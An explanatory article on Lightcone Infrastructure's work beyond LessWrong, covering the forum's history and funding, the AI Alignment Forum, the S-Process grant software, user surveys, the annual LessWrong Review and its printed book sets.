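# Lightcone Infrastructure's software, publishing and design work beyond LessWrong

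## Lightcone Infrastructure and how it came to build more than LessWrong

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that builds websites, software and meeting space for people concerned with the long-run future, especially the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Its best-known product is LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. The same small staff built the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on making AI systems pursue intended goals, and the S-Process, software that helps philanthropists divide money among applicants. They also run a yearly review of LessWrong posts, have printed the winners as books, and design websites for other groups, including the one for the AI 2027 scenario. Lightcone also owns a conference campus called Lighthaven, and the donors who support its other work cover the campus's losses.

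### From a failing website to a wider organisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded LessWrong in 2009. He and his colleagues stopped maintaining it around 2012, and by 2016 activity had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. Oliver Habryka, who now runs Lightcone, gave this account in a funding application on Manifund, a site where projects seek donors. He blamed the decline on outdated forum software and a lack of dedicated moderators. In 2017 he rewrote the software from scratch, relaunched the site late that year and recruited a team to look after it.

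The team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure on 1 October 2021. Its announcement gave a strategic reason for the change as well as a comic one. In 2017, Habryka had believed that a broken website was holding back a community with great potential to affect the long-term future. By 2021 he still thought the website was important but no longer thought it was enough, because conversations with more than a thousand users had persuaded him that much of what they contributed ran through other channels. His team had already expanded its work beyond the website. It had written grant-making software that had helped distribute over $30 million, supported hundreds of meetups, helped build two other forums, held a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people and opened a shared office in the Bay Area.

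One reason the team changed its name was that the old one had become confusing. The LessWrong team now included a smaller "LessWrong team" that ran the website, and Habryka found himself telling a meeting that LessWrong needed to decide what the LessWrong team's top priority for LessWrong should be. His colleagues laughed, and he concluded that the team needed a new name. In physics, the future light cone of an event is everything that a signal from it could ever reach. Habryka liked it as a symbol of how much of the universe humanity might one day fill with flourishing life.

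The new organisation formally had a site team and a campus team, but staff move between projects. In late 2025, a staff member told a sceptical donor that each project had one or two people, and that often only one or two of the core team concentrated on LessWrong itself. Lightcone recruits people to work this way. In one hiring post, it asked for at least basic programming skill and listed excitement about Edward Tufte, who writes on the visual display of information, among the signs of a good fit. For years the group was not a separate legal entity, and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit, held its money and employed its staff. Habryka moved the work into a separate charity at the time of the Manifund application.

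### Shared forum software

Habryka's team published the code behind LessWrong as open source, so anyone may copy and alter it. One adopter was the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The Progress Forum and a forum attached to Sam Harris's Waking Up app also adopted the code. Lightcone Infrastructure said in its 2023 funding appeal that it had written much of the Effective Altruism Forum's code. The Alignment Forum is a subset of LessWrong with its own front page.

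Sharing code lets a group open a forum with voting, threaded comments and moderation tools without paying to develop them, while keeping its own membership and rules. LessWrong can also adopt improvements that other forums make. For example, LessWrong has a format for short, informal posts called quick takes, and Habryka says the Effective Altruism Forum's developers did most of the work of finding a display that made it succeed.

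Old shared code also causes problems. By 2025 the LessWrong code had grown so tangled that AI coding assistants struggled to navigate it, and Habryka could not get the site to run as fast as he wanted. The team spent about eight staff-months moving it to Next.js, the web framework Lightcone uses for all its other projects. In Lightcone's December 2025 fundraising post, Habryka reported that the site was faster than ever and that coding agents had much less trouble with the code. He published no measurements of either improvement, and he acknowledged that the decision had been controversial among his staff.

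### Karma, and how visible to make a short post

LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Users also earn karma from others' votes on what they write. Votes from users with high karma count for more than those from newcomers, and anyone can cast a strong vote on a particular item. The front page has traditionally ranked posts by karma with a discount for age, so a new post with a modest score can appear above an older one with a large score. Habryka calls this fundamentally the same algorithm as that of Hacker News, a technology news site that he estimates handles almost a hundred times as many submissions a day. He infers that LessWrong could take many more good-faith posts and rely on karma to pick out the ones worth reading.

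One commenter, whom Lightcone Infrastructure quotes at length, wants weighted voting abolished on the ground that the site's structure encourages groupthink. The concern is probably that if established users have the heaviest votes, and newcomers gain weight by writing what those users like, voting power will tend to go to people who share the prevailing opinion. That makes karma questionable evidence of quality, but Habryka used it that way when he defended Inkhaven, a residency in November 2025 at which 41 writers each published a post every day. Residents' posts averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for everyone else's that month. LessWrong's users evidently preferred the residents' posts, but this would do little to convince the critic of weighted voting that those posts were better.

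Habryka counts voting as part of design. He thinks people use the term too narrowly, to mean making pages attractive, when the difficult part is deciding what a site lets its users do, how prominent to make each option and what to reward. His example is quick takes, a format for short posts. Displaying short posts as prominently as essays makes authors feel that the stakes are high, so they don't post half-formed thoughts, while hiding short posts means that nobody reads even the few that deserve a wide audience. The version that worked keeps short posts subdued by default but lets the best become about as visible as the best full posts. Habryka says the format took off only in 2023, once the display was right.

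He gives no figures for this, and other things changed on LessWrong in 2023, when public interest in AI surged. One user gave the claim some support, remarking that by September 2025 most of the interesting discussion on the site was happening in short posts, but added that it had moved back to full posts after Inkhaven began. So the display of short posts may well have changed what people wrote, but so did putting 41 writers in one place and requiring an essay a day.

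A donor argued to Habryka that social networks succeed or fail mostly on culture, moderation and publicity, and that LessWrong needs better posts, which rearranging the page will not supply. Habryka answered that most of the site's traffic goes to posts more than a year old, so how readers find their way among some 100,000 posts matters a great deal. That is a good answer about reading, but a weaker one about writing, which was the donor's main complaint. He has a better case on moderation, because if a site's design rewards bad material, moderators will have to keep removing it.

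New submissions to LessWrong more than tripled during 2025, and many of them were machine-written text that breaks the site's rules. Lightcone rebuilt the moderators' review screen to work like a fast email program, and Habryka says this cut processing time by roughly 40%. Lightcone also added a front-page feed that mixes new writing with the archive, though Habryka admits that it shows him too many old posts and too little current discussion.

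### Who pays

LessWrong earns almost nothing and relies on donors to cover the rest of its costs. Habryka once calculated that advertising on 20 million page views a year, at about $2 per thousand views, would bring in $40,000, against costs of more than $1 million.

According to Habryka, writing for Lightcone Infrastructure, Lighthaven spent about $3.6 million in 2025 and earned $3.2 million, leaving donors to cover $400,000. LessWrong and all the other projects cost about $1.7 million, and a Lighthaven mortgage payment deferred from 2024 cost another $1 million, so donors had to cover $3.1 million in total. With no deferred payment to make in 2026, Habryka asked for about $2 million to keep everything going through that year and hoped for $3 million. Below $1.4 million, he expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling Lighthaven. He promised to find a decent home for LessWrong's content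 but did not expect to want to run the site on a much smaller budget.

Given that last remark, the $1.4 million partly reflects what Habryka is willing to run. Mikhail Samin, who has urged people not to donate, objects that supporting LessWrong costs far less than Lightcone spends. He is right if he means servers. The budget in the Manifund application allots $100,000 a year to LessWrong's hosting and software subscriptions and $1.3 million to its core staff. Donations pay almost entirely for programmers and designers, some of whom spend part of their time on other projects. One person who had given $100,000 the year before declined to repeat the gift, and would have preferred that one or two people maintain LessWrong while the rest did research or built something new.

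Lightcone's policy is to pay those staff roughly 70% of what Habryka thinks they could earn in industry. It stated this in its renaming post, with salaries starting at $150,000. Defenders thought it fair that people who care about a project should bear some of its cost. A critic replied that paying people less the more they share their employer's values gives them a reason not to share those values, or to lie about it. By 2025 pay had fallen below 70%, though it is still not low for a charity. One commenter divided Lightcone's salary bill among its six core staff and got about $230,000 each. At that rate, the eight months spent on the LessWrong code cost around $150,000.

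Large foundations have mostly stopped funding Lightcone. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, used to support it. Eli Rose, who worked on several of those grants, has explained that Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy's money, left this field before his team could decide whether to continue. The remaining funders are private individuals and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn through the S-Process. About half of that fund's evaluators have had to recuse themselves from evaluating Lightcone because they know its staff too well. The fund offered to add 12.5% to donations in the 2026 appeal, up to $325,000. The rate would have been 25%, but Tallinn was withholding half of his support until the total withheld reached $1.29 million, because he had earlier helped Lightcone pay a settlement to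 the bankruptcy estate of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange.

The donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, has shown $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million. This is not a final total, because large donors could also give directly, but it suggests that Lightcone raised enough to survive. The organisation was still operating in July 2026, when it launched Lightcone Commons, a grant-making platform that grew out of the S-Process. The platform charges funders 3% of what they give away. Habryka expected a first round of $15 million to $25 million, which would yield $450,000 to $750,000 at the full rate, before discounts for the largest funders and the cost of handling the grants. If rounds of that size recur every three months, as he hopes, fees could come to rival donations. By autumn Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants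 were decided.

Lightcone does not appear to have published an appeal for 2027 by early December 2026, though it published the previous year's only on 13 December. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) focused on Lightcone Commons in *Giving Tuesday*, his donation advice from the start of December 2026.

Lightcone also earns money from client work, on varying terms. Scott Alexander, promoting the 2026 fundraising appeal in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*, listed four websites that Lightcone had designed for others: those for AI 2027, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI Lab Watch, and Deciding to Win, a report on reforming the US Democratic Party. Lightcone received around $100,000 for AI 2027, less than it spent on salaries for the job, because the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, was short of money at the time. Lightcone's donors therefore paid for part of that website.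 The Deciding to Win team paid the market rate, which Habryka had a legal reason to charge. A charity of Lightcone's type may not campaign for candidates, so he kept his staff away from the content and billed for the work as any contractor would. Lightcone doesn't charge LessWrong's users. It also handles money for a few smaller projects, mostly without the 6% to 12% fee that fiscal sponsors usually take.

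Most of these figures come from Habryka, who runs Lightcone and published nearly all of them while fundraising. He is well placed to know the costs, but his figures can be loose. The Manifund application puts LessWrong and other online work at 60% of the budget, then a few lines later at $1.4 million of $2.7 million, which is 52%. His estimates of reach and influence call for more caution. He reported nearly twice as many LessWrong visitors in 2025 as in earlier years, but warned in a footnote that automated traffic had probably doubled the apparent increase. The people who vouch for Lightcone also tend to have ties to it. Mowshowitz, who has called it his top choice for donations, sat on the board of its former parent charity and signed up as a paid evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Alexander worked on AI 2027. Rose is less closely tied, since he evaluated Lightcone as a funder and says he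 owes it no personal debt. He thinks LessWrong has done a lot of good, but that an extra dollar spent on it may achieve much less than the average one.

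## The AI Alignment Forum and the S-Process: evidence from user surveys

Lightcone's research forum and its grant-making software do similar jobs. Researchers use the Alignment Forum to pick out writing that deserves their colleagues' attention, and evaluators use the S-Process to pick out applicants that deserve money. Most of the evidence about the effects of both comes from surveys and testimonials.

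### How the Alignment Forum works

The forum replaced a site for highly technical discussion that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, set up around 2015. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (July 2018), Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team explained that the old site was difficult to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. It also served only one approach to alignment, the mathematical study of reasoning agents, and Arnold wanted people with different approaches to talk to each other. Habryka opened the finished site on 29 October 2018 with the post *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. His team imported everything from MIRI's forum and redirected the old addresses.

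The forum has 50 to 100 members, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*, the team's August 2021 guide. Members can post and comment without approval, and they can promote other people's work from LessWrong. The team usually offers membership only after several existing members are excited about a person's work, partly because each new member becomes a curator for everyone else. Doing alignment research for a living does not qualify someone to join. A board drawn from the main research organisations oversees major decisions.

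When a member posts on the Alignment Forum, a copy automatically appears on LessWrong, where any user can comment and see all the comments. Alignment Forum readers see only the comments written or promoted by members, so they get a short discussion among specialists.

The Alignment Forum also has its own karma score. LessWrong's main score combines votes from both sites, and a smaller score beside it counts only Alignment Forum votes. The Alignment Forum shows only the second score. A post that is popular with general readers but not with specialists will therefore score high on LessWrong and low on the Alignment Forum. Arnold wanted the separate score to reflect technical researchers' opinions. Under his beta rules, if an administrator moved a LessWrong user's comment to the forum, that user could gain the right to vote there without gaining the right to post.

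Someone who isn't a member of the Alignment Forum can publish on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes the post to the forum. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit work to the forum directly. Submissions enter a queue, and the team promises to decide within three days and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence. The post goes up on LessWrong in the meantime, so the administrators can see whether members are discussing it before making a decision. If they accept it, the author can reply to comments on it at the forum without being a member.

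Earlier in 2021, a researcher who had summarised 70 papers on interpretable machine learning with a colleague complained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* of being refused membership after a long and opaque process. A member of the team replied that communication had been poor because the applicant went through an intermediary, and added that the team accepts almost no applications. One defender of the policy pointed out that anyone can read the forum's discussions, whereas most academic fields hold theirs in private. That answers a charge of secrecy, but a rejected researcher still wouldn't know what was missing. Another critic thinks the threshold for membership is so high that LessWrong has become the real alignment forum. A non-member whose posts sometimes appeared on the forum found the selection haphazard and worried that the resulting profile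 would give visitors a misleading idea of their work.

### Learning the field from public writing

Habryka recalls that in 2017 people learned about alignment mainly by talking to a few researchers, chiefly those around MIRI and Paul Christiano, who was then at OpenAI. Learning it from public documents took more than 200 hours, if it was possible at all. He wanted the Alignment Forum to make the field's core ideas available to anyone who could read, and he thinks that by 2020 a newcomer could learn them in 20 to 30 hours.

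His team prepared for this by recruiting authors. It launched the forum with three series of introductory posts, publishing about one post a day. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Christiano wrote about training AI systems in stages, with a person and existing AI assistants together teaching the next assistant. Rohin Shah, who later joined DeepMind, compiled a series on how a machine might learn human values.

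Shah wrote in 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". He had helped to write the materials he was rating. It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the forum, because its contributors might have written something similar for their own sites, though perhaps not at the same time or for the same audience.

Some testimonials are more specific about what people would have done otherwise. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, was studying philosophy when he began writing on LessWrong. He says an academic paper on the same topics took him ten times as long to write, then years to publish and more years to draw replies from strangers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic first understood the whole of Christiano's research programme from a Q&A that Alex Zhu posted, and he thinks this helped him decide to work on it. These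 accounts make it plausible that the sites sped up some careers, although Habryka chose which testimonials to quote.

The forum's guide for beginners, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, is out of date. In November 2026 it still recommended the three launch series and one later series by Richard Ngo. A reader who had followed the list in late 2021 found its first item confusing as an introduction. Another noticed that the list contained nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, which has since become a major part of the field. A member of the team agreed that the guide needed updating and invited readers to send a replacement paragraph.

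### What the surveys measured

Open Philanthropy has twice surveyed people it believed were doing the most promising work on global catastrophic risks, such as AI safety. It asked which organisations, people and programmes had drawn them into this work or made them more effective.

About 200 people responded in 2020. Open Philanthropy weighted their answers by how valuable it expected each person's work to be, and compared the credit each organisation received with what it had spent. LessWrong, counted from its relaunch, cost $46 per weighted impact point. A point means nothing outside the survey, so the figure is useful only for comparison. The careers charity 80,000 Hours cost $88 per point, the Centre for Effective Altruism with its forum $223, and the Center for Applied Rationality $273. Only SPARC, a summer programme for gifted teenagers, did better than LessWrong, at $9, and volunteers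 did most of its work. Open Philanthropy chose the organisations partly by whose budgets were easy to obtain, so some that it left out may have done better than LessWrong.

About 350 people responded to the survey in 2023. They went through a long list of possible influences and were then asked for their top four. LessWrong received 40 mentions, not counting 45 for Yudkowsky's writing, much of which LessWrong hosts. Lightcone's other work received 15. 80,000 Hours received the most, with 125, followed by university groups, with 90.

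Habryka divided these totals by spending and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. He called this an abuse of numbers and concluded only that Lightcone was competitive with the best. The ranking is fragile because, on the annual budgets he used, Lightcone would have fallen behind if it had lost eight of its 55 mentions, and Open Philanthropy had rounded every total to the nearest five.

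Neither set of published results has a separate figure for the Alignment Forum. Since everything on the forum also appears on LessWrong, respondents might not have known which site to credit. The surveys therefore can't show whether a restricted forum achieves anything that LessWrong alone would not.

Eli Rose considers the surveys good evidence that the two sites had a large effect on people's careers and work. He thinks there were enough respondents to make the totals fairly robust, but he worries more about how they were selected. The survey reached people who had ended up doing work that Open Philanthropy admired, and they are likely to have had good experiences with whatever led them to it. People who were put off the subject by LessWrong would not have been invited. The survey did ask about harmful influences, but Rose doubts that it captured them well.

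The choice of respondents may also have favoured LessWrong in a way that Rose does not mention. Open Philanthropy decided whom to invite and how much each answer should count. If its staff got their idea of promising research partly from LessWrong, they would have tended to rate people influenced by LessWrong highly.

Rose's doubt about the value of an extra dollar also applies to the cost figures, which are averages. LessWrong's users write most of its content without pay, so a basic version of the site might provide much of the benefit. Rose guesses that LessWrong's returns diminish three to ten times as steeply as those of many other grantees, a number he calls "very made-up". If this meant that LessWrong's next dollar did a third to a tenth as much good as its average dollar, while the other organisations' next dollars matched their averages, LessWrong's figure would rise from $46 to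 between $138 and $460. It would then rank below 80,000 Hours, and perhaps below every other organisation in the 2020 comparison.

Habryka replies that the basic version would not last. He attributes the original site's collapse partly to its failure to adapt to mobile phones, and expects the current one would die within three or four years if development slowed greatly. One case is weak evidence for that forecast, but his argument persuaded at least one donor who had doubted the value of new features.

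### Groupthink, blogs and peer review

People who got into the field through LessWrong are also poorly placed to notice if the site has narrowed the field's thinking. Czynski, in *Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, argues that weighted votes narrow it by shaping what readers believe about one another. Prominent writers may well have earned their heavier votes, but when those votes decide what appears at the top, everyone sees the result and knows that everyone else has too, and the community comes to assume that the prominent writers are right. A reader who turns off the weighted scores cannot escape this effect, because other people still see them. Czynski's mildest remedy is to keep displaying weighted scores but sort posts by a plain count of votes. One commenter, who claims to have first proposed weighted voting for LessWrong, agreed that the effect was a serious drawback, though not necessarily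 one that outweighs the benefits.

The danger seems greater on the Alignment Forum. Its voters know the subject better than LessWrong's do, but they are few, and a newcomer joins by impressing several existing members. That may be hard for a researcher who thinks the members share a mistaken assumption. The main safeguard in the design is that such a researcher can still publish on LessWrong.

Effective Altruism Forum users have also argued about whether vote power should scale with karma. One user reported having an ordinary vote worth 2 points and a strong vote worth 6, while a user with under 100 karma has votes worth 1 and 2. In the discussion under *Vote power should scale with karma*, a defender of the system replied that people with high karma generally have good taste and that strong downvotes rarely bury good posts. The defender admitted that the system could fail if established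 users held to an old orthodoxy that newcomers wanted to abandon. Critics fear that roughly this has already happened, and someone who shares the established users' taste is poorly placed to rule it out.

A successful central forum may also draw writers away from independent blogs. One commenter in the debate over Czynski's post suggested that slightly worse writing from outside the forum could be worth more to readers if it brought a wider range of opinion. Habryka believes the forum mostly produces writing that would not otherwise exist. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has said that LessWrong made him feel better about polishing and posting previously private dialogues, which supports Habryka's view. Habryka's other example is weaker. Christiano published *What failure looks like*, one of his most influential essays, only on the Alignment Forum, although he has his own alignment blog. The forum may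 have prompted him to write it, or he might have written it anyway and posted it on his blog.

The forum's founders saw voting as a faster kind of peer review and thought a forum would serve the field better than a journal. Votes give quick feedback, but voters don't have to read closely or give a reason. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, a member of the LessWrong team acknowledged that many people in the field wanted more review. The team hesitated to build anything official because alignment researchers do not yet agree on what good work looks like. Lightcone's annual Review, in which users reassess older posts, provides some of the review people wanted.

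A separate group has since started a journal for the field, and described its plans in *An Alignment Journal* in April 2026. The journal will pay its reviewers, who also write their own abstract for readers. Reviewers remain anonymous while they assess a paper, but their names appear by default if the journal accepts it. Philanthropists are to fund the Alignment Journal, which lists Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, among its advisers. By September it was inviting submissions of selected papers, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October, as its organisers announced in *The Alignment Journal*.

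| | Alignment Forum | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|
| When readers see the work | At once, on LessWrong at least | During review, on the journal's homepage |
| Who judges it | Any member who cares to vote | Reviewers assigned to the paper, including volunteers |
| What the judge provides | A vote, and perhaps a comment | A full review and an abstract |
| What the judge receives | Nothing | Payment and, by default, public credit |

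Paying people to read papers closely should produce better criticism, but of far fewer papers. Habryka has long disliked anonymous review before publication, and thinks that good reviewers deserve public recognition. The journal publicly recognizes its reviewers, at least for the papers it accepts. It is too new to know whether they notice errors that the forum's readers miss.

### How the S-Process divides money

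Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, called recommenders, estimate how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do, which expresses their opinions more precisely than a vote. The estimates normally fall as an applicant receives more, because the first dollars pay for the most urgent needs. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their estimates. Funders make similar estimates for the evaluators, to show how much money they would trust each one to direct.

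The software then simulates the evaluators spending that money in small steps. At each step, one evaluator gives money to the applicant they think would do the most good with the next dollar, given what everyone has allocated so far. Funders can adjust the results before committing.

Suppose that Ana and Ben have $40,000 to divide between a laboratory, a course and a newsletter. They take turns to allocate $10,000, and none of the applicants can use more than $20,000. This is how much good they think each grant would do:

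| | Laboratory: first, then second $10,000 | Course: first, then second $10,000 | Newsletter: first, then second $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, then 5 | 7, then 6 | 0, then 0 |
| Ben | 8, then 6 | 5, then 4 | 9, then 4 |

Ana first gives $10,000 to the laboratory, a grant she values at 10. Ben gives $10,000 to the newsletter, which he values at 9. Ana values the laboratory's next $10,000 at 5, so she funds the course instead, at a value of 7. Ben then gives the laboratory its second $10,000, which he values at 6. The laboratory ends with $20,000, and the course and the newsletter with $10,000 each.

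A committee that averaged the two sets of scores would have split the money equally between the laboratory and the course. The newsletter would have received nothing, because its average of 4.5 for its first grant is just below the course's 5 for its second. Under the S-Process, one enthusiastic evaluator is enough to get a project funded. The fund intends this, since it would rather support projects that excite someone than projects that everyone finds acceptable, but one evaluator's mistake can also get a bad project funded.

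In the same example, if Ben had to recuse himself from judging the newsletter because its editor was his friend, the newsletter would get nothing and the course would get the extra $10,000. Lightcone is often in the newsletter's position because so many of the fund's evaluators have to recuse themselves from judging it.

Evaluators can also gain by misreporting. If Ana pretended that the laboratory was worthless, she would spend both her turns on the course, and Ben would still give the laboratory its first grant. Ana's benefit, by her real values, would rise from 22 points to 23, while Ben's would fall from 28 to 26. Discussion among the evaluators may expose this, and a funder who noticed it could give Ana less to allocate next time.

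By late 2024, the S-Process had helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Lightcone's own Lightspeed Grants distribute more than $100 million over five years. Habryka's best guess is that it roughly doubled the good this money did, and he is more confident that the gain was at least 20–30%. Even the lower estimate would be worth as much as another $20–30 million in donations, or about ten years of what Lightcone now asks from its donors. But he has published no calculation behind these figures, and he is judging software his own team built.

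Lightcone also receives money from the fund whose software it helped to write. The recusal rule limits favouritism by friends, and it probably costs Lightcone more than any influence over the design has gained it. Habryka also chose not to seek money from Lightspeed Grants, because he thought running a grant programme that funded Lightcone would create bad incentives. The lack of any outside test is therefore a stronger reason to doubt his estimate than the conflict of interest. A funder could give the same applications to an S-Process panel and an ordinary committee, then ask judges a few years later to rate the grants without knowing who had chosen them. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, though Lightcone Commons could attempt one if it holds the regular rounds Habryka hopes for.

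## The LessWrong Review and its printed books: evidence from votes and readers

People who judge a grant a few years later know more than the evaluators who made it. Lightcone already runs a similar delayed check on LessWrong posts, called the LessWrong Review. Every winter since 2019, users have nominated, criticised and voted on posts from the previous calendar year.

### Why the Review waits a year

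A new post's karma depends partly on fashion and on who happens to visit the site that week. LessWrong describes the Review as something like its own peer review, and holds it when posts are one to two years old so that the hype can fade and readers have time to find flaws. By then, users can also say whether a post changed how they think or work.

RobertM, a member of the LessWrong team, gave another reason when he announced the latest Review in *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025). Mathematicians can check a proof and physicists can often repeat an experiment, but most LessWrong posts make claims that nobody can easily test. He therefore wants users to revisit the ideas that once excited them and ask whether those ideas still make sense. He is one of the team's sceptics about the Review, but his colleagues argue every year over whether it is worth the time and decide that it is.

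The Review takes about two months:

1. For two weeks, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes. A post needs at least two positive votes to go on.
2. For about a month, users write reviews, and authors may review their own work. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote.
3. For two weeks, users vote on the remaining posts. The voting page makes them at least skim the reviews first.

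Negative reviews count towards these thresholds, so someone who criticizes a post that nobody else has reviewed helps it into the final vote. One user proposed that critical reviews shouldn't count. Critics can already avoid this problem by waiting for someone else to review the post favorably, but they have to keep checking.

The team has had a similar argument about nominations. Habryka thought a negative vote was a good reason to review a post, because few people bother to vote against something unless they think it is bad in a way that matters. The latest rules still require two positive votes, so a post that many people consider harmful can be reviewed only if at least two others vote for it.

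### What a vote costs

The Review uses quadratic voting. Each voter has 500 points, and the number of points a vote uses grows roughly with the square of its strength. Under an exactly quadratic rule, a vote of 1 takes 1 point, a vote of 2 takes 4 and a vote of 10 takes 100. Voters can express a strong opinion about a few posts, but this leaves them far fewer points for the rest.

A commenter on *2018 Review* (2020), in which Ben Pace of the LessWrong team published the first results, found a way for voters to save points. Suppose the ballot has 50 posts and a voter gives five favourites +10 each, which uses 5 × 100 = 500 points. Giving the favourites +9 and the other 45 posts −1 would use only 5 × 81 + 45 × 1 = 450 points. Each favourite would still be 10 ahead of every other post, so the ballot would have the same effect on the ranking, with 50 points left over. In general, for fixed gaps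 between the votes, a ballot uses the fewest points when its votes average zero.

The real saving is smaller because LessWrong doesn't use the full square of a vote's strength. In the later Reviews, votes of 1, 4 and 9 take 1, 10 and 45 points, so a vote of strength *n* takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points. By this formula, the first ballot would take 275 points and the second 270. The 2018 software probably used the same formula, since one user reportedly used 465 points on a vote of −30, and 30 × 31/2 is 465. But because of a bug that year, the first unit of every negative vote took no points. The second ballot would then have taken only 225 points, making the trick well worth using.

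Recent ballots offer only vote strengths of 1, 4 and 9. Each voter has 500 points, enough for eleven votes of 9, and the software scales down the votes of anyone who uses more. One user complained that most people haven't read enough posts to use all their points, which gives very active users more influence.

Only users with at least 1,000 karma could take part in the first Review, but by the Review of 2022 posts, anyone who had registered before January 2022 could vote. In the two most recent Reviews, however, LessWrong has multiplied each person's votes by the power of their strong vote, which rises with karma. Czynski's objection to weighted karma therefore also applies to the Review, which is a less independent check on karma than it could be.

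### Turnout and winners

In the first Review, 59 of 430 eligible users (about 14%) voted on 75 posts, for which 39 users had written 120 reviews. The latest finished Review covered posts from 2024, and RobertM announced its outcome in February 2026 in *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*.

| | Posts from 2018 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts published that year | Over 2,000 | 4,826 |
| Posts in the final vote | 75 | 196 |
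| People who wrote reviews | 39 | 94 |
| People who voted | 59 | 363 |
| Author of the top post | Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant | Joe Carlsmith |

Demski and Garrabrant won with "Embedded Agents", which had also appeared on the Alignment Forum. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, had six posts in the top 50. His winning post was apparently an essay on "green", the colour of nature and acceptance in the card game Magic: The Gathering. LessWrong puts it first among the year's best posts.

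More people vote now, but most of them vote on only a few posts. Only 135 of the 363 voters cast votes on six or more of the 196 finalists. The number of reviewers has stopped growing. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) reports exactly 100 reviewers for the year before, when there were 209 finalists.

The typical post in the first Review received only 17 votes, so the exact order means little. Pace calculated that two or three people with moderately strong opinions could move such a post about ten places, and he trusted the ranking to within roughly that distance. The team also forgot to shuffle the ballot for the first half of the voting period, and 15–30% more people voted on the posts near the top of the page.

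It is unclear whether the Review of 2025 posts has opened, because no announcement is easy to find. Each of the last six Reviews opened in the first five days of December, so this one is at most slightly late.

LessWrong has no Review for posts from before 2018, though readers have asked for one. The Effective Altruism Forum, which shares LessWrong's code, used the Review's format and voting system for a single review of its own first decade, titled *Forum review: the best of EA 2011–2020*. One user there hoped it would become annual and replace the forum's existing prize.

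### What a high rank is worth

The Review's results differ from the karma scores. In the first Review, the correlation between a post's karma and its vote total was only 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. It was 0.43 without one post that voters had marked down heavily because of who wrote it. So people changed their minds about some posts, or different people were voting. The excluded post also suggests that voters were not always judging the writing.

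Pace said that several reviews in the first year had substantially changed his mind, but RobertM said in 2026 that few reviews had influenced his own votes. According to *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review* (2026), RobertM's team had already extended the discussion phase that winter because the leading posts had received too little thorough criticism.

A commenter on RobertM's announcement objected that the Review is badly designed for finding out whether LessWrong is full of nonsense, because it is a search for the best posts, with no attempt to refute them. The commenter wanted an "anti-review" of posts that were widely loved and turned out to be false. Another user replied that such posts could be found by looking for high karma and poor Review results. That method would find posts people no longer like, but it would miss the more dangerous false posts that people still love.

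A high rank shows that some of LessWrong's keenest users still valued the post after a year or more, a test few blog posts could pass. But people who had lost patience with the site probably didn't vote, and voters could reward a post for being useful, original or often quoted. A post's rank can also depend on whose votes are counted. When the team counted only the votes of Alignment Forum users in the first Review, a technical question by Paul Christiano, "Are minimal circuits daemon-free?", rose into the overall top ten.

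Wherever LessWrong promotes a winning post, it now also shows the first line of any critical review that has at least 10 karma, so readers can at least see that informed people disagree. For example, one of the leading posts from 2023, about keeping untrusted AI systems under control, appears with an objection from the researcher John Wentworth.

### Three sets of books

In December 2020, the team began taking orders for *A Map That Reflects the Territory*, a book of the winners of the first Review. It soon sold 1,000 copies, about 17 for every person who had voted. After the Review, one commenter had doubted that many people beyond the voters would want such a book.

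The set has five volumes, called *Epistemology*, *Agency*, *Coordination*, *Curiosity* and *Alignment*. In *The LessWrong 2018 Book is Available for Pre-order* (2020), Ben Pace said it contained 41 of the top-voted essays from over 2,000 posts, along with some comments, reviews and extra essays for context. He and Jacob Lagerros, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the books with the rest of the LessWrong team. Each volume measured 4 by 6 inches, because people who tried samples actually read the ones that size. The set cost $29 with shipping.

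The editors generally worked down the ranking until they ran out of room, skipping posts that would not suit a book. They left the year off the cover because people who heard the working title, "The LessWrong Review 2018", assumed that the contents were out of date or that they would have to read each year's set in order. Some readers thought the final title misleading, since anyone who picked up a LessWrong volume called *Epistemology* would expect the site's best writing on the subject from any year. Their objection was reasonable, although the preface explains how the Review works.

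*The Engines of Cognition* followed in December 2021. It collected more than 50 essays from 2019 in four larger volumes and sold for $30. The design firm Asimov Collective did most of the production work, and a Canadian company printed the books. Pace wrote in *Book Launch* (2021) that his team and the designers used an early image generator to make about 60 pictures for each essay, then picked one. Readers loved the look of the books, but one sent a long list of faults, including page footers too close to the edge and references that were hard to read. Pace agreed about the references, which he had finished in a hurry.

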